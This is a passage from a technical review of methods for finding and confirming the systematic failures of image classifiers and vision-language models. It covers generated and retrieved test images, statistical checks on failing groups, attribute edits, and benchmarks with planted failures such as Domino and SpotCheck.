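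The search found that several ImageNet classifiers mistake a small orange minivan, seen from behind in front of a snowy forest, for a snowplow. A vision transformer made this mistake on 300 of 1,000 generated images, although changing only one attribute of an ordinary minivan picture did not cause an error. Metzen and colleagues suggest that this happens because snowplows are often orange and near snowy forests, and because a rear view hides the fact that the minivan has no plow. In another experiment, a network almost always recognised generated people as human, but it labelled up to 25% of the images of some groups, including old African men with long hair, as apes.

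To check the minivan failure on real photographs, the researchers searched a web collection for matching pictures and selected 16 by hand. Each classifier misclassified between six and eight of them as snowplows. ConvNeXt-B made the mistake on six of the 16 photographs, but on only 1% of the generated images. So the failure also occurs on real photographs, but the error rate on generated images can be a very poor estimate of how common it is.

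Generation is slow, so the choice of prompts matters. In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024) tested a dog classifier on 1,032 combinations of weather, location, time of day, colour and viewpoint. Generating 50 usable images took about 12 minutes per combination on one GPU, or roughly 200 hours in total. At that pace, generating the 9.1 million Persian cat images would take about four years.

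Bayesian optimisation saves time by using the results so far to decide what to test next. The program tests ten random combinations and fits a simple model to the classifier's accuracy on them:

predicted accuracy = constant + weather effect + location effect + time effect + colour effect + viewpoint effect

The program then tests the combination that seems most likely to be worse than any found so far, adds the result to its data, fits the model again and repeats. Le Coz and colleagues had already tested all 1,032 combinations, so they could check how quickly the program found the worst tenth. It found all 103 after testing between 300 and 400 combinations, or about 60 to 80 GPU-hours. Metzen and colleagues' selection rule was hardly better than picking combinations at random.

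This comparison suits Bayesian optimisation, because the attributes affected the dog classifier in largely predictable ways. The formula adds up separate effects, so it would be poor at predicting a failure like the orange minivan, which occurs only when several attributes are combined. Testing every trio at least once guards against missing such failures. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that their program can miss a combination that is hard for an unusual reason.

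In both methods, people choose the attributes, as in *Gender Shades* and ImageNet-X, but adding one takes a word in a prompt instead of thousands of labels. This also makes it easy to test conditions that don't matter. For example, the colours for dogs included green and blue.

### Searching billions of photographs

Retrieving real photographs avoids the generator's mistakes. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, which lets a person search LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images with text from the web. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching images. The user then marks a few of the tested model's answers as right, wrong or off-topic.

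AdaVision then combines the topic's embedding with those of up to three marked images, preferring failures, and searches again, so each round moves towards images like the ones the model got wrong. A small classifier trained on the user's marks ranks likely failures first, and GPT-3 suggests new topics.

Gao and colleagues tested this with 40 people who had studied machine learning. Each person did one 15-to-20-minute round with AdaVision and one with a plain CLIP search. Participants found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. Twelve found at least two distinct failing topics with it, while only one did with the plain search. Participants discovered, for example, that a large ImageNet classifier predicts "microwave" for empty kitchen counters, and that Google's commercial object detector misses stop signs partly covered in snow.

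The team also compared 30 AdaVision topics with 30 descriptions from Domino by collecting new photographs for each. The table gives the average failure rates, and two ways of writing Domino's descriptions account for the ranges:

| Photographs | ViT-H/14 (a large vision transformer) | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain topic, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino's descriptions | 7.3–8.6% | 20.4–25.5% |
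| AdaVision's topics | 28.5% | 56.9% |

These averages exclude the Domino descriptions that were nonsensical or did not mention the class, which made up a third of the descriptions written with one method and more than 60% of those written with the other. AdaVision also had some advantages, since its users searched the same collection that supplied the new photographs (though the team excluded pictures the users had seen), while Domino had only ImageNet's validation images to work with. But the failures also occurred outside LAION-5B. On AdaVision's topics, the large classifier was wrong on 27% of the photographs from LAION-5B and 23% of those from Google.

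AdaVision depends on CLIP to find images that match a description, and CLIP gets worse at this as descriptions become more complex. AdaVision also takes its images from a web collection, which is a poor source of medical or satellite images.

*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) automates the search for pictures in which a vision-language model reports an object that is not there. A classifier makes a similar mistake when it labels a hummingbird feeder with no bird "hummingbird". DASH asks the model "Can you see a [object] in this image?" and looks for pictures where the model wrongly answers "yes".

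It creates search queries in two ways. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. A second version turns each description into an image and adjusts it to minimise

−log P(model answers "yes") − log(1 − P(detector finds the object))

The first term favours images that fool the model. The second uses a separate object detector to keep the object out of the picture. DASH uses the generated image only to search for real photographs, so the generator's mistakes do not end up in the results. It retrieves photographs that resemble the generated image from ReLAION-5B, a revised version of LAION-5B, and keeps those where the model answers "yes" and the detector does not find the object. It then retrieves 50 neighbours of each to see whether similar pictures also fool the model, and clusters the ones that do.

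For 380 objects and three vision-language models, DASH found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. Searching with generated images found 1.8 times as many photographs as searching with written descriptions, and the photographs were stranger. Both kinds of query found waterfalls and open water that one model mistook for dams. The generated images also led to cartoon frogs, orange leaves and bare feet, which people would be unlikely to put on a list.

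The detector sometimes misses the object, and then the model's "yes" is right. Augustin and colleagues checked ten photographs per object for one model and found that 5.2% contained the object and another 7.8% were ambiguous. They also checked 137 apparent errors by the same model on POPE, a widely used test with human labels, and found that 25.5% of the pictures contained the object.

Many of the failures DASH found are specific to the models it tested. Of the photographs, 18% also caused errors in Qwen2-VL-72B and 11% in Llama 3.2-VL, both from 2024. DASH needs enough similar pictures to establish that a failure is systematic, and even a collection of billions of photographs has too few for some failures.

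*GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) fills such gaps by generating the final images too. It makes small, visible changes to a photograph until a model reports an absent object, such as a knife next to a banana. It succeeded on 28% to 32% of the starting photographs for three models. When people checked GHOST's images, 89% of their answers agreed that the object was absent. DASH found failures in only 0.1% of the same collection of 118,000 photographs, but it was built to search billions of images. GHOST shows that small changes to many ordinary photographs can fool models, but it doesn't show how often such pictures occur.

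Other recent work also varies the questions. *FuzzingRL* (2026) changes both the image and the question. The 2026 method by Jain and colleagues trains a model to generate harder questions, and it found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative.

### When the generator draws the wrong thing

If the prompt is "a salt shaker with a slice of lemon" and the generator draws only the lemon, a classifier that outputs "lemon" is right. A search that takes the correct label from the prompt would count this as a failure, and if the generator makes the same mistake repeatedly, the search would report a failure mode that does not exist.

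Wiles and colleagues measured the risk by generating ten images for each of 200 classes. They found that 3.95% of the images did not show the requested class and 1.45% showed something from a different family of objects. The 1.45% figure is the relevant one because their method ignores confusion between classes in the same family. It is higher than the baseline failure rates of all three classes in the first table. Porcupines were the only class the generator consistently got wrong, so the average may overstate the problem for flies or crayfish. However, the check used simple prompts, and Wiles and colleagues note that generators make more mistakes when a prompt describes several objects.

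As precautions, Metzen and colleagues give the word "minivan" extra weight in the prompt and rank combinations by the classifier's median confidence over 16 images, which a few bad images barely affect. In the test with cars, CLIP classified 89% of the images as matching the requested combination. The researchers also compare classifiers, because if ConvNeXt-B correctly labels nearly all the orange minivans that another network labels as snowplows, the images probably do show minivans. These precautions don't help if most of the images for a prompt fail to match it and no classifier assigns them the intended class. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that only a person could reliably detect that.

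Le Coz and colleagues filter the images instead. They keep an image only if CLIP matches it to its own prompt better than to any of the other 1,031. For some prompts, they had to generate hundreds of images to get 50 that passed. The images that passed still sometimes had the wrong viewpoint, and nearly all the pictures of a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night looked like cartoons. When the prompt said "snowing" instead of "raining", the cartoon style disappeared. An engineer who saw only the accuracy figures might blame the rain for errors that the cartoon style could have caused. Filtering may also hide failures, since CLIP could reject the unusual pictures that are hardest for the classifier.

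Generated images can also be too easy to classify. Wiles and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that failed on 8% to 18% of ImageNet's real test images of cats, flies and crayfish, but on less than 1% of the generated ones. They suggest that the generator produces more typical examples.

Newer generators do not necessarily solve this. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025, including Flux and Qwen-Image. The newer ones followed prompts more closely but produced a narrower range of pictures when the prompt gave only a class name. These pictures were relatively easy for classifiers trained on real photographs. Detailed captions restored much of the variety, but fine textures remained unrealistic.

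Results from Adamkiewicz and colleagues suggest that a newer generator could make an open-ended search less productive, although they studied generated images as training data rather than as tests. A search with detailed prompts should benefit more from a newer generator, because it relies on the generator to follow instructions. However, newer versions do not always follow instructions better. When Metzen and colleagues planted known errors in a classifier, they found the errors much more reliably with Stable Diffusion 1.5 than with 2.0 or 2.1, apparently because 1.5 followed the prompts more faithfully.

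*FineGRAIN* (2025) sorts generators' mistakes into 27 types and has people check for them in images from five models, including Flux and Stable Diffusion 3. *FailureAtlas* identified more than 247,000 groups of prompts that Stable Diffusion 1.5 gets wrong, and linked these errors to a shortage of similar training images. This link is a particular problem for finding failures, because the main reason to use a generator is to produce rare combinations. It therefore becomes more important for a person to look at the images before blaming the classifier as the combinations get rarer.

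## Describing a group and confirming that the model fails on it

Most searches end with a set of pictures or a short phrase. Before engineers can act on this result, someone has to turn it into a statement about the model, such as "the detector misses stop signs in snow", and check that it is true. If it is false, a carmaker could needlessly photograph snowy roads or delay a launch in snowy regions. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* and point out that earlier studies rarely made the check. For instance, the practitioners who tried Barlow described the groups they saw, but nobody tested whether their descriptions were right.

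### How often people describe a failure correctly

Johnson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and chose five classes: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They ran Domino and PlaneSpot on photographs the network had not trained on, and took the top four groups per class from each method. For comparison, they made another four groups per class by drawing misclassified photographs at random, which brought the total to 60 groups.

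Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each looked at 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they saw 20 photographs with the model's mistakes marked and wrote one hypothesis describing where the model does badly. The study collected 180 hypotheses, three for each group.

To test a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank the photographs of the class by similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched it. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on 100 typical photographs of the class.

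By this standard, 73% of the hypotheses from Domino's groups were right, compared with 49% from PlaneSpot's and 35% from random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The 35% is surprisingly high for groups with no intended theme. Students may have guessed from general knowledge what makes an object hard to recognise, which could also explain some of Domino's successes.

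Coherence was a poor guide to whether a hypothesis was right. Students marked how many of the 20 photographs fitted their own description. The average was about 13 for Domino and PlaneSpot and 9 for random errors. Among the Domino and PlaneSpot hypotheses, this number had almost no correlation with being right (0.06). When at least 15 photographs fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were right, compared with 61% overall.

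The students also disagreed about what the groups showed. All three wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three wrote different ones for 30%. Different descriptions of a group can all be correct, since a model can fail on several overlapping kinds of picture. One person's description is therefore only one candidate, and it makes sense to collect several and test them all.

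The exact percentages depend heavily on how one finds the matching photographs. Johnson and colleagues repeated the scoring in two other ways. The first compared the matching photographs with the whole class instead of 100 typical examples. The second also changed the search, ranking photographs by how much better they fitted the hypothesis than the plain class name.

| Source of the group | Typical examples as baseline | Whole class as baseline | Whole class, changed search |
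|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |

The ranking of the three sources is the same in every column, so it is better supported than any single figure. But it comes from only one network, five classes of familiar objects and 15 students. The significance tests treat the hypotheses as independent, although each student wrote 12 of them and there were three for each group. Doctors looking at X-rays might interpret the groups better than these students did, or they might disagree just as much.

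Two features of the scoring probably also affected the results. The researchers dropped 44 of the 180 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each. Many of these presumably described rare conditions, where failures lower average accuracy least. The matching photographs also came from the same collection that Domino and PlaneSpot had searched, so they could include the mistakes that had prompted the hypothesis, which would make all three sources look better than they are.

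### Why a convincing group can mislead

To put numbers on Plumb and colleagues' example of zebras with people, suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of zebras, 200 of which include people, and a model is right on 90% of the photographs with people and 90% of those without. It makes 100 mistakes, 20 of them on zebras with people. A method that groups similar mistakes could return exactly those 20 photographs.

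Those photographs all fit the description "zebras with people", and the model misclassified all of them. But people appear in 20% of both the misclassified photographs (20 of 100) and the correctly classified ones (180 of 900), so they are common among the mistakes only because they are common in zebra photographs.

The method used the model's mistakes to choose the images, so the error rate of the returned group is weak evidence of the error rate on everything that fits the description. Examining the group more closely cannot fix this. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this explains why coherence did not predict correctness, since slice discovery methods meet their own objective when they return images with many errors. Several of their participants asked to see how the model did on more photographs than the 20 in the group.

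*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) treats slice discovery as a way to generate hypotheses, and presents a separate tool, SemSlicer, for validating them. SemSlicer is meant to find every example that meets a written criterion, whether or not the model got it right.

A group can also be too narrow. If a model fails on all zebras but the method returns only zebras with people, an engineer might collect more photographs of zebras with people when the model should be trained on more zebras of every kind. Testing the model on zebras without people exposes both mistakes. If the error rate is the same with and without people, whether it is 10% or 80%, the people are not causing the errors.

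### Groups that look bad by chance

Even a method that ignored the model's mistakes when forming groups would return some bad ones by luck. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of images. A random group of 50 images should contain about five errors, but there is a 2.5% chance that it contains ten or more. Among 1,000 random groups, about 25 would therefore have at least double the base error rate. The risk falls quickly as groups get larger:

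| Images in each group | Errors needed to double the base rate | Groups out of 1,000 that reach it by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 133 |
| 50 | 10 | 25 |
| 100 | 20 | 2 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.02 |

A search over combinations of attributes commonly produces thousands of groups. These groups often overlap, so a few chance errors can appear in many of them. An engineer might see "at night", "at night, wet road" and "at night, parked car" near the top of the list and take them as three pieces of evidence, when all three come from the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues warn that groups are especially likely to reflect a handful of mistakes when the test set is small or the model is nearly perfect. A model with 99% accuracy on 5,000 images makes only 50 errors, but a method set to return 25 groups will still return that many.

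### Keeping the search and the confirmation apart

The simplest protection is to search for failures in one set of images and confirm them on another. If the 25 groups above arose purely by chance, images of the same kind from the second set will have an error rate of about 10%. If the failures are real, the error rate will be high again, as it was for most of the failure modes that PRIME found in animal photographs.

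The engineer has to confirm the failure on a different set of images from the one used to find it, even if the model trained on neither. Johnson and colleagues used images that the model had not trained on, but they searched and confirmed on the same set. The engineer also has to settle on the description before looking at the second set. Someone who tests "zebras with people", sees no gap, and then tries "zebras with children" on the same images has started a new search.

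Splitting the data leaves fewer images of each kind. Suppose a condition doubles the error rate from 10% to 20%, and 50 images in the second set meet it. An engineer who required at least ten errors to confirm the failure would wrongly reject it 44% of the time. For rare conditions, it is better to search all the existing images and collect new ones for the confirmation.

### Correcting for the number of tests

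A significance test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the model were no worse on the group than elsewhere. The usual threshold of 5% allows one false alarm in 20 tests of groups with no real gap. Chung and colleagues calculate that with eight independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 groups, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.005%. A group of 50 images with five expected errors would then need 16 errors to meet the threshold. The correction is much milder if the engineer uses the search only to choose 20 candidates and tests those on new images. The threshold is then 0.25%, and 13 errors are enough.

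The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts some false alarms but limits their share. It sorts the p-values of all *m* groups from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

*k*-th smallest p-value ≤ (*k* ÷ *m*) × *q*

The correction then reports the *k* groups with the smallest p-values. On average, at most a share *q* of the reported groups are false alarms, under assumptions about how the tests depend on one another. With 1,000 groups and *q* at 10%, a search could report ten groups if the tenth smallest p-value is no more than 0.1%. Allowing some false alarms suits failure searches because a false alarm takes some of an engineer's time, while a missed failure could harm someone. Zhang and colleagues found that GH-ESD's results hardly changed when they applied this correction to its language hypotheses.

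Both corrections require the number of tests in advance, which is unknown in an open-ended search. Slice Finder therefore uses α-investing, which starts with a budget of allowed error, uses some or all of it on each test, and restores some whenever a test finds a significant gap. Slice Finder tests the largest groups first, since their gaps are the most likely to be real, and uses the whole available budget on each test. Chung and colleagues found α-investing slightly more accurate than the other two corrections on census data.

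A statistically significant gap may still be too small to matter. With enough images, a difference of half a percentage point can be highly significant, so Slice Finder also sets a minimum effect size.

### Putting an interval on the gap

A confidence interval for the error rate on the group shows both whether the model does worse there and by how much. Suppose the model is wrong on 10 of 50 new images that fit the description, against a well-measured base rate of 10%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%, so the gap could be anything from 1 to 23 percentage points. This is good evidence that a gap exists but very weak evidence about its size. With 40 errors in 200 images, the interval narrows to between 15% and 26%.

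These intervals are valid for one group chosen in advance. If an engineer calculates 1,000 of them and looks at the worst, that interval will usually be too pessimistic about the model. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) construct intervals that hold for all groups in a collection at once. They resample the data with replacement many times, and each time they record the largest deviation of any group's gap from its original value. These deviations determine how wide the intervals must be. Small groups' gaps fluctuate the most, so the method rescales the deviations by group size to stop the smallest groups from making every other interval uselessly wide.

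Cherian and Candès applied a related method to COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They tested 58 groups defined by race, gender and age, using records of 6,781 people. The method flagged groups whose rate of false "high risk" labels was more than five percentage points above average, while limiting the expected share of wrong flags to 10%. It requires only the model's answers and each person's group membership, so it should work equally well for images once someone has labelled them by group.

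The guarantee is harder to apply when someone writes the descriptions after looking at images, because it covers a collection of groups that the engineer can list, such as every combination of 40 attributes. Nobody can list everything that a person who wrote "broccoli on pizza" might have written instead. It is then safer to test the model on new images.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calculates similar intervals without redrawing the data, which is several orders of magnitude faster. But its method certifies a model as fair whenever the intervals are compatible with no gap, so a model can pass just because the sample is small. For example, eight errors in 50 images are compatible with the base rate of 10%, but also with an error rate of 28%. An engineer should clear a group only if the whole interval lies below the largest acceptable gap.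 If it doesn't, and the interval also includes zero, the result is "unknown". Zhang and colleagues got this result for one of their hypotheses, cars badly hidden by trees, because they had too few examples.

### Writing a description that others can apply

The quality of a confirmation depends on the description it tests. Johnson and colleagues asked participants for a single concept that another person could quickly check against a new image. "Small tennis rackets" does not qualify because people disagree about what is small, so the researchers suggested "tennis rackets designed for children" instead. They also ruled out descriptions that joined two ideas with "or", which students had often written in a pilot study. One example was giraffes either in silhouette or with a striped animal.

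Even a clear phrase needs rules for borderline cases. For "a photo of people feeding a giraffe", the researchers required a person to be in the picture and either the person or the giraffe to be holding food. They took these rules from the photographs the student had marked as fitting. While labelling, they did not know which method had produced the hypothesis or how the model had done on the photographs. Knowing that the model failed on a photograph could make someone more willing to decide that it fits the phrase.

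### Collecting the matching images

Ideally, the engineer draws images at random and keeps those that fit the description, regardless of what the model predicts. This often takes less time than expected. If a condition occurs in 5% of a class, finding 50 examples takes about 1,000 judgements, or less than an hour at three seconds each. At 0.1%, it takes about 50,000 judgements and 42 hours, so people use a search engine instead.

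Searching for photographs with CLIP returns a biased sample. Johnson and colleagues' network recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that best matched "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. CLIP probably ranks pictures higher when the object is large and unobstructed. If an engineer finds the failing group with CLIP and compares it with the whole class, this bias could hide a gap of 30 percentage points. Comparing the group with photographs found in the same way removes some of the bias, which is why the researchers used typical examples as their main baseline.

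The wording of the search also matters. For five test hypotheses, Johnson and colleagues compared the ordinary CLIP search with the one that ranks photographs against the plain class name. On photographs they had confirmed by eye to fit the descriptions, the network's accuracy was 47% with the ordinary search and 30% with the other.

The images that a search fails to return may also be the hardest ones. Gannamaneni and colleagues express this as a sum:

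true error rate = *r* × (error rate on the images found) + (1 − *r*) × (error rate on the images missed)

Here *r* is the share of matching images that the labelling model finds. If CLIP finds 80% of the snowy stop signs, and the detector misses 30% of those and 70% of the rest, the true error rate is 38%. An engineer who checked only CLIP's results would report 30%.

AdaVision searches near earlier mistakes, which biases its sample toward images the model gets wrong. This helps it find failures, but measuring how often the model fails on a group requires new photographs chosen without that search.

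Finding counterexamples deserves as much effort as finding further failures. Counterexamples include images that fit the description but that the model gets right, and images that lack the attribute but are otherwise similar. Johnson and colleagues note that most tools show people more pictures like those that suggested the hypothesis. They propose retrieving evidence against it instead, to counter people's tendency to look for confirmation.

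### Changing only the attribute

A performance gap on new images shows that the model fails under a condition, but the condition may not be the cause. Photographs of stop signs in snow may also be darker, and the signs in them may be farther away. A carmaker deciding whether to launch in a snowy region can act on the gap alone, because its cars will encounter the snow and the darkness together. An engineer who wants to fix the model needs to know which of these conditions causes the errors.

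The best test is to change the suspected attribute and leave everything else as it was. For some attributes, the engineer needs only a camera, for example to photograph the same purse with its buckle covered and uncovered. For others, the engineer can edit the image. The engineer then compares the model's answers on the two versions of each picture and counts how many go from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. If adding snow to 100 pictures turns 15 correct answers into errors and five errors into correct answers, snow lowers accuracy by about ten percentage points. If snow had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

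Some of the experiments described earlier did a simple version of this by adding a copyright tag to a picture of a Ferrari or noise to the water around male ducks. The results are convincing because the effects were large and the changes were easy to understand, though noise also makes a picture look unnatural.

*LANCE* (2023) produces more natural changes. A language model alters a text prompt for a test image, and an image generator edits the picture to match. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) adds or removes attributes in a similar way and measures how the classifier's score changes. In its experiments on faces, an age classifier was 95% accurate overall but 68% accurate on people with bangs. A gender classifier was also 95% accurate overall but 91% accurate on people wearing makeup. These percentages show the size of the gaps but not their cause, because people with bangs may also differ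 from other people in age, hairstyle and much else.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, automate the cycle of guessing, testing and revising. Their system, SAIA, uses the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to suggest what a vision model depends on. It tests each idea by generating and editing pictures, for example by changing the colour of a suit. After it reaches a conclusion, another copy of the language model writes prompts for images of the object with and without the attribute. If the vision model's scores for the two sets are not clearly different, SAIA looks for the reason and starts again. In one case, it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears in educational settings, then found that pictures of children playing with the bears scored highest.

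Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial models with planted dependencies, such as a bird detector that responds more strongly to birds on a beach. GPT-4 judged which descriptions were more accurate. When the dependency was strong, it preferred SAIA's descriptions to those of three simpler systems by a modest margin, between 59% and 62% of the time. The final check helped more when a model depended on two attributes together. SAIA identified both attributes in four of five such models, while a similar system without the check did so in none. When either attribute alone was enough, SAIA found both in only one of five models, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

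Using SAIA, Li and colleagues also found that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, a detector trained for driving, gives pedestrians higher scores near crosswalks. The second finding could matter greatly for safety, but they measured scores rather than errors, and a pedestrian away from a crosswalk may get a lower score and still be detected. To establish a failure mode, someone would have to edit the crosswalks out of real street photographs and count how many pedestrians the detector then misses. SAIA's final check also compares different generated pictures, so other details can vary along with the attribute.

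Faults in image editors can make an edit a misleading test of cause. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) examined null-text inversion, the editing technique that *LANCE* uses, and found that the result depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Even replacing an attribute word with a synonym could change how well the edit worked. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) describes attribute amplification, in which strengthening an edit also exaggerates attributes that should have stayed the same. An edit meant to make someone look older might also make them look more masculine, and the engineer could wrongly blame age for the classifier's mistake.

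Looking at the edited pictures catches the obvious cases where the editor itself causes the model's errors. To catch subtler ones, the engineer can run each photograph through the editor without asking for any change. If the model makes as many new errors on those copies as on the copies with added snow, the editor is causing the errors, not the snow.

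## Measuring how many failures a method finds

Confirming a failure on new images shows that the failure is real, but not how many others the method missed. Calculating the share found would require a full list of the model's failures, which nobody has for a real model. Stanford AI Lab points out that looking through the groups a method returns cannot reveal how many it missed, because the missed failures are not among them. Chen and colleagues add that they could find no standard way to evaluate these methods, partly because people label and define attributes differently even for the same images.

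To test a method, researchers train a model to do badly on a kind of image they have chosen, then check whether the method can find that failure without being told what it is.

### Domino's 1,235 tests

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe one such test in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*. They trained a network to detect neckties in CelebA's photographs of celebrities, using 30,000 images chosen so that ties and glasses usually occurred together (a correlation of 0.8). The network learned to treat glasses as a sign of a tie. It was right on 99.1% of people without a tie, but on only about half of those who wore glasses. Domino, which had no access to the glasses labels, returned a group of 69 images. The ten most typical all showed people with glasses and no tie, so the precision-at-10 was 100%.

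Eyuboglu and colleagues repeated this with 1,235 trained models. Of these, 984 classified photographs, 221 classified chest X-rays and 30 classified recordings of brain activity. The planted failures have the three causes that the team had found in published cases:

| Cause | How the team plants it | Strength | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare slice | Keep few training images of one subclass | 1–10% of the class | 202 |
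| Correlation | Choose images so that the class and another attribute tend to occur together | Correlation of 0.2–0.8 | 706 |
| Wrong labels | Change some of the labels in one subclass | 1–30% of the labels | 327 |

A model qualifies only if its accuracy on the planted slice is at least ten percentage points lower than on other images. The method under test searches one set of images and then sorts a second set into the groups it learned. For each planted slice, the framework takes the best-matching group and calculates its precision-at-10.

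Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, and earlier methods identified at most about 24%. Even Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the slices, although every slice corresponded to a label in the dataset.

These figures may understate Domino's performance, because a trained model can also fail on kinds of image that nobody planted, and finding one of those failures doesn't count as a success. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also used simulated models, in which a program generates the predictions. For photographs, the predictions are right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% outside it. The errors are otherwise random, so a second kind of failure is unlikely. Methods usually score higher on simulated models, but the planted accuracy gap also tends to be larger than in trained ones, so the higher scores don't show how much unplanted failures affect the results.

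Some of the planted failures may not be failures. Yu and colleagues checked the 886 publicly available settings and found that the model did better on some slices than it did overall, so no method should be expected to find those slices.

### What a confusion matrix can find

Eyuboglu and colleagues also tested a baseline that groups images by their cell in the confusion matrix, without using an embedding. A confusion matrix counts how often a model gives each answer for each true class. For a tie detector, it has four cells: ties found, ties missed, false alarms and correct "no tie" answers. For correlated slices in photographs, this baseline worked better than Domino's mixture model.

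The necktie example shows why. Suppose the test images include 10,000 people without a tie, 140 of whom wear glasses. The network gives a false alarm on 70 of these 140 people and on 20 of the others, for the same 99.1% accuracy on people without a tie. Anyone who looked through the 90 false alarms would probably notice that 70 show someone in glasses, so a clustering algorithm would add little.

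This matters for the overall score because 57% of the 1,235 models have correlated slices. Domino's advantage is clearer for the other two causes, rare and mislabelled slices. On photographs with these slices, its average precision-at-10 was 0.64, about twice that of GEORGE, the next-best method when all the methods used CLIP's embedding. It makes sense for an engineer to check the cells of the confusion matrix first and use a slice discovery method for the failures they don't explain.

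### Measuring coverage and false alarms

A group can have a high precision-at-10 and still cover only part of a failure. Plumb and colleagues point to examples in the Domino paper where the planted slices were people with glasses, people with brown hair and smiling people. Domino returned groups of men with glasses, women with brown hair and smiling women. Every image belonged to the planted slice, but an engineer could wrongly conclude that the model was biased by gender.

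Precision-at-10 also does not penalize false alarms, because the framework scores only the best-matching group. A method that returns one good group and nine meaningless ones gets the same score as a method that returns only the good group.

Measuring both coverage and false alarms requires knowing every failure of the model. SpotCheck, a test by Plumb and colleagues, makes this possible with artificial images. A program draws squares, rectangles, circles and text in different sizes, colours and textures, and a network learns to tell whether a picture contains a square. Six to eight attributes vary in each collection of images. Each model has one to three planted failures, each combining five to seven attributes, such as an orange striped square on a speckled background with text nearby.

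Plumb and colleagues plant each failure by choosing a kind of image and giving every training image of that kind the wrong label. The resulting networks classified almost none of the images in the planted failures correctly, but were right on about 99% of other images, so they can have few failures besides the planted ones.

They then score the groups in two steps. A found group belongs to a true failure if a large enough share of its images come from that failure. A true failure is covered if the groups that belong to it together contain a large enough share of its images. The two scores are

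discovery rate = true failures covered ÷ all true failures

false discovery rate = groups that belong to no true failure ÷ all groups returned

Groups can cover a failure jointly because a person who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can work out that the model fails on zebras.

Suppose a model has two true failures with 100 images each, and a method returns three groups that do not overlap:

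| Group | Images | Images from the first failure | Images from the second failure | Largest share from one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 55 | 0 | 92% |
| B | 30 | 27 | 0 | 90% |
| C | 50 | 0 | 20 | 40% |

With both thresholds at 0.8, groups A and B belong to the first failure. Together they contain 82 of its 100 images, so the first failure is covered. Group C belongs to neither failure because only 40% of its images come from the second one. The discovery rate is therefore 1/2 and the false discovery rate is 1/3. If the ten most typical images in group C all came from the second failure, the method would score a perfect precision-at-10 for both failures.

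*CB-SLICE* gives more weight to the purity of each group than to covering the whole planted failure, because a broad failure, such as one on blond men, may contain separate problems with young men and with men who have rosy cheeks. This is reasonable if the problems need different repairs. But if someone is deciding where a model is safe to use, learning about only part of a failure could be dangerous.

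### How the methods scored

Plumb and colleagues tested four methods on 100 SpotCheck models, with both thresholds at 0.8. They also planted failures in networks that detect animals, vehicles or furniture in COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. For example, an animal detector might be trained with wrong labels on all pictures of zebras, or on all pictures of elephants with people. The task is harder with real photographs, so they lowered both thresholds to 0.5.

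| Method | Discovery rate, artificial images | False discovery rate, artificial images | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

All four methods found far fewer failures in photographs than in artificial images, even though the thresholds were looser. The ranking also changed, with Domino overtaking Spotlight. Plumb and colleagues attribute this partly to CLIP, which suits photographs better than drawings of squares. High scores on artificial images are therefore a poor guide to how many failures a method will find in a real application.

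PlaneSpot did best in both tests, but Plumb and colleagues designed both PlaneSpot and SpotCheck. Its lead over Domino on photographs is also uncertain, since each score has a standard error of 0.05. There is no false discovery rate for the photographs because the networks in that test could have failures besides the planted ones, so a group that matches no planted failure might still be a real one.

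All four methods, including PlaneSpot, tended to merge failures. In the artificial images, merged groups held between 33% and 57% of the images in the missed failures, depending on the method. Spotlight correctly grouped an average of 46% of the images in the failures it missed, below the 80% threshold.

### What makes failures hard to find

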